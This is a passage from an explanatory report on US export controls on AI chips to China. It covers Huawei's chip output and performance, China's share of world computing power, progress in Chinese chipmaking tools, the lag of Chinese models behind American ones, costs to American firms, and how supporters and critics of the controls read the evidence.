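Huawei's output was at most 6% of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of the estimate's uncertainty ranges. If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The Ascend 950 does about one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. That is half the TPP of Nvidia's H100 and less than a sixth of the B300's 54,000. It is also below the estimated 12,000 of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, which used much larger dies, many of them from TSMC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because larger ones are more likely to contain defects, which is a bigger problem at SMIC. Losing TSMC therefore seems to have reduced the performance of Huawei's chips as well as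 their number.

The gap is smaller for running language models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, slightly more than the H100 and half as much as the B300. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would make them equal in bandwidth per dollar. At the price China Economic Review reported, the B300 offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar as the 950DT.

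Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192. In those larger systems, data moving between distant chips has to cross shared links, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well this works. Its software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and failed, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

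Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200's speed in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived. Huawei may get there sooner. It has brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

### China's share of world computing power

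Epoch AI uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share is therefore about 14% of America's, already above the 10% cap that Moolenaar proposed.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had put the United States' share at about 75% and China's at 15%, but it counted only supercomputers known from public information, so the two estimates don't show that China's share fell. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated their Chinese figures as lower bounds because the figures covered only verified systems.

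Researchers can check some sites using satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI looked for signs in satellite images that the cooling towers were running, estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, and combined this with company statements about the chips inside. The site has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

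A count of chips inside China doesn't cover all the computing power Chinese developers can use, because some rent chips abroad. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but it left out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, for which no reliable public figure exists.

Comparing Huawei only with Nvidia also understates the American lead, because Google designs its own AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, more than twice what Huawei was expected to make all year.

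### Progress in chipmaking tools

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. Naura's revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, to almost 30 billion yuan. But sales figures don't show whether its machines can make advanced chips, since many Chinese fabs were buying equipment to make older types of chips. Government policy also creates part of the demand. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

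SMIC's results are a better test, although it still uses foreign machines. According to Epoch AI, its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines and China probably won't have its own until after that.

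In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

China has more room to progress in stacking chips. Huawei plans to start stacking processor dies in its Ascend line in 2030, using hybrid bonding, which joins them directly, copper to copper. The export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines, and Naura introduced its own in March 2026. Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

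### How far behind Chinese models are

The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, so researchers often use the gap between open-weight and closed models to estimate how far China is behind the leading American companies. *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculated the gap for each leading open-weight model using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI has a similar index, and its *Open-weight models* adds a separate comparison for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compared models' results on public tests with their results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

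| Estimate | Skills tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, mid-2026 | General | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8–10 |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate Chinese models' abilities, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public questions. All these comparisons also cover only released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

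Estimates also differ on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* showed the general gap shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A single release can change the result, so neither trend is strong evidence about the controls.

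The leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. BIS put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu, but the listing didn't stop the company from building competitive models.

Chinese developers have partly made up for having fewer chips by training their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that this could undercut the chip controls. It drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) described these documents as showing increasingly sophisticated methods. A small gap between American and Chinese models could therefore mean that computing power matters less than officials thought, or that Chinese companies are benefiting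 from American computing power without owning the chips.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the restrictions on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* reported similar caution across the industry.

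The shortage of computing power now affects customers. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In an article on how a lack of computing power was slowing new models, Caixin reported that DeepSeek's users ran into limits on its chat service from November 15.

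Moonshot has also given the clearest estimate of the effect on model development. It normally releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast covers one company, and the November 2026 rule does not cut off overseas computing entirely. Still, the forecast suggests that renting computing power overseas had been keeping Moonshot to its six-month schedule.

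Some shortages have causes other than the controls. American AI companies also limit heavy users when demand exceeds their capacity. Chinese companies have less money for chips, too. According to Epoch AI, the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the controls have cost American companies

Nvidia's losses are the easiest to see but the hardest to attribute to the controls. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's business in China had "dropped to zero", Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia has since made some licensed sales there. The American controls don't account for the whole loss, because Beijing also discouraged purchases. And when Nvidia could sell every advanced chip that TSMC made for it, it often sold the chips China didn't buy to other customers.

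American toolmakers lost less than they first expected. Lam Research had forecast that it would lose at least $2 billion in sales in 2023. But its sales in China rose from a little over $5 billion in its 2022 financial year to more than $6 billion in 2024, as Chinese fabs bought machines that it could still sell. Some of those purchases were stockpiling of machines that the fabs would otherwise have bought later.

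The best-known study of the wider cost is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used data on supply relationships to identify American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had restricted, and compared each supplier's share price around the announcement with the price expected from the overall market's movement. The average supplier lost about 2.5% of its value, or $857 million, and the losses totaled $130 billion. The suppliers' profits, staff and bank lending also fell relative to those of similar companies. They dropped other Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced them with customers in the United States or allied countries.

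The $130 billion is a fall in market value over a short period, so it measures what investors expected, not sales that companies lost. The study also covers restrictions on many kinds of Chinese company, so its total isn't the cost of the AI chip controls. Its finding about unrestricted customers matters more for policy, because it means a narrow rule can end much more trade than BIS intended.

Opponents of the controls also argue that lost sales leave less money for research. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group predicted that a complete ban on selling chips to China would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue and force deep cuts in research. The actual controls are far narrower, and research spending has risen. Nvidia's rose from $7.3 billion in the year ending January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, and Applied Materials' from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $3.6 billion in 2025.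 Both might have spent more if their sales to China had been unrestricted, but the AI boom has so far outweighed any loss.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

To measure what the controls did, a researcher would need a second China that faced no controls but was otherwise the same. No other country outside the American alliance system has a similar chip industry, AI sector and government budget, so none can serve as a substitute. Comparing China with the United States is also a problem because the controls affected both countries, as chips that Nvidia couldn't sell in China went to American data centres.

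A comparison of China before and after October 2022 does not isolate the effect of the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Chinese companies might have spent far more on chips in 2023 than in 2022 with or without the controls.

Stockpiling also makes it hard to tell when the controls had an effect. Chinese companies bought heavily before the controls on chips, HBM and machines took effect, so imports rose before each rule and fell after it. Looking only at the months after a rule will therefore exaggerate its effect. Looking at Chinese chip output a year later may miss the effect, because Huawei was still using old stock. Smuggling and renting also made the controls less strict in practice than on paper for the companies involved.

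Chinese industrial policy also makes the effects of the controls harder to isolate. Beijing set up its main state fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. By July 2022, three months before the first AI chip rule, TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. The controls can't have started China's push to make its own chips, though they probably gave private companies more reason to join it.

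Researchers can still trace how a particular control worked, and HBM is the best case because it had only three main suppliers and the control has a clear starting date. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the control took effect. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that the HBM shortage led to this design, which fits the supply figures well. The case shows that the control constrained Huawei, but not how much it delayed Chinese models.

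### How supporters and critics read the figures

Supporters of the controls point to how few chips Huawei can make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that 3 million exported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since those chips would equal about 3 million H100s in computing power, more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. The article also claimed that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's newer figures suggest that this is overstated, because a hundredfold increase from 2026 would bring Huawei close to Nvidia's expected 2028 output.

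Critics point to the small gap between American and Chinese models and argue that the controls have shut American companies out of a market while pushing Chinese ones to support Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in one year, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. This is a failure if the aim is to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports strict controls, replied that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips anyway by restricting American ones, and that equipment controls limit how many Huawei can make.

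Supporters and critics of the controls can both explain away inconvenient results. Supporters can blame a strong Chinese model on smuggling or distillation, and critics can say the controls caused Chinese advances that Beijing had been funding for years. Some possible results over the next two years would be harder for one side to dismiss.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. If Huawei's output of chips with HBM then falls sharply, that will be good evidence that the memory control works. If output keeps growing without large-scale smuggling, Chinese memory makers will have overcome the control sooner than Epoch AI expects.

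The remote-access rule offers a way to test whether the controls slow the development of Chinese models. If Moonshot and its competitors keep releasing major models every six months after they lose large rented clusters, computing power was a weaker constraint than supporters of the controls believe. Longer gaps between releases would be evidence that the controls work, but the concurrent American crackdown on distillation could also cause them. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing companies that relied heavily on rented chips with those that had enough of their own in China, if the companies disclosed how much they rented.

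If a Chinese developer trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, that would show that Huawei's software had become good enough for the most demanding work, but not that Huawei could supply every company that wanted to do the same. Similar evidence for the equipment controls would be a fab making 7-nanometre chips in volume without American, Dutch or Japanese machines.
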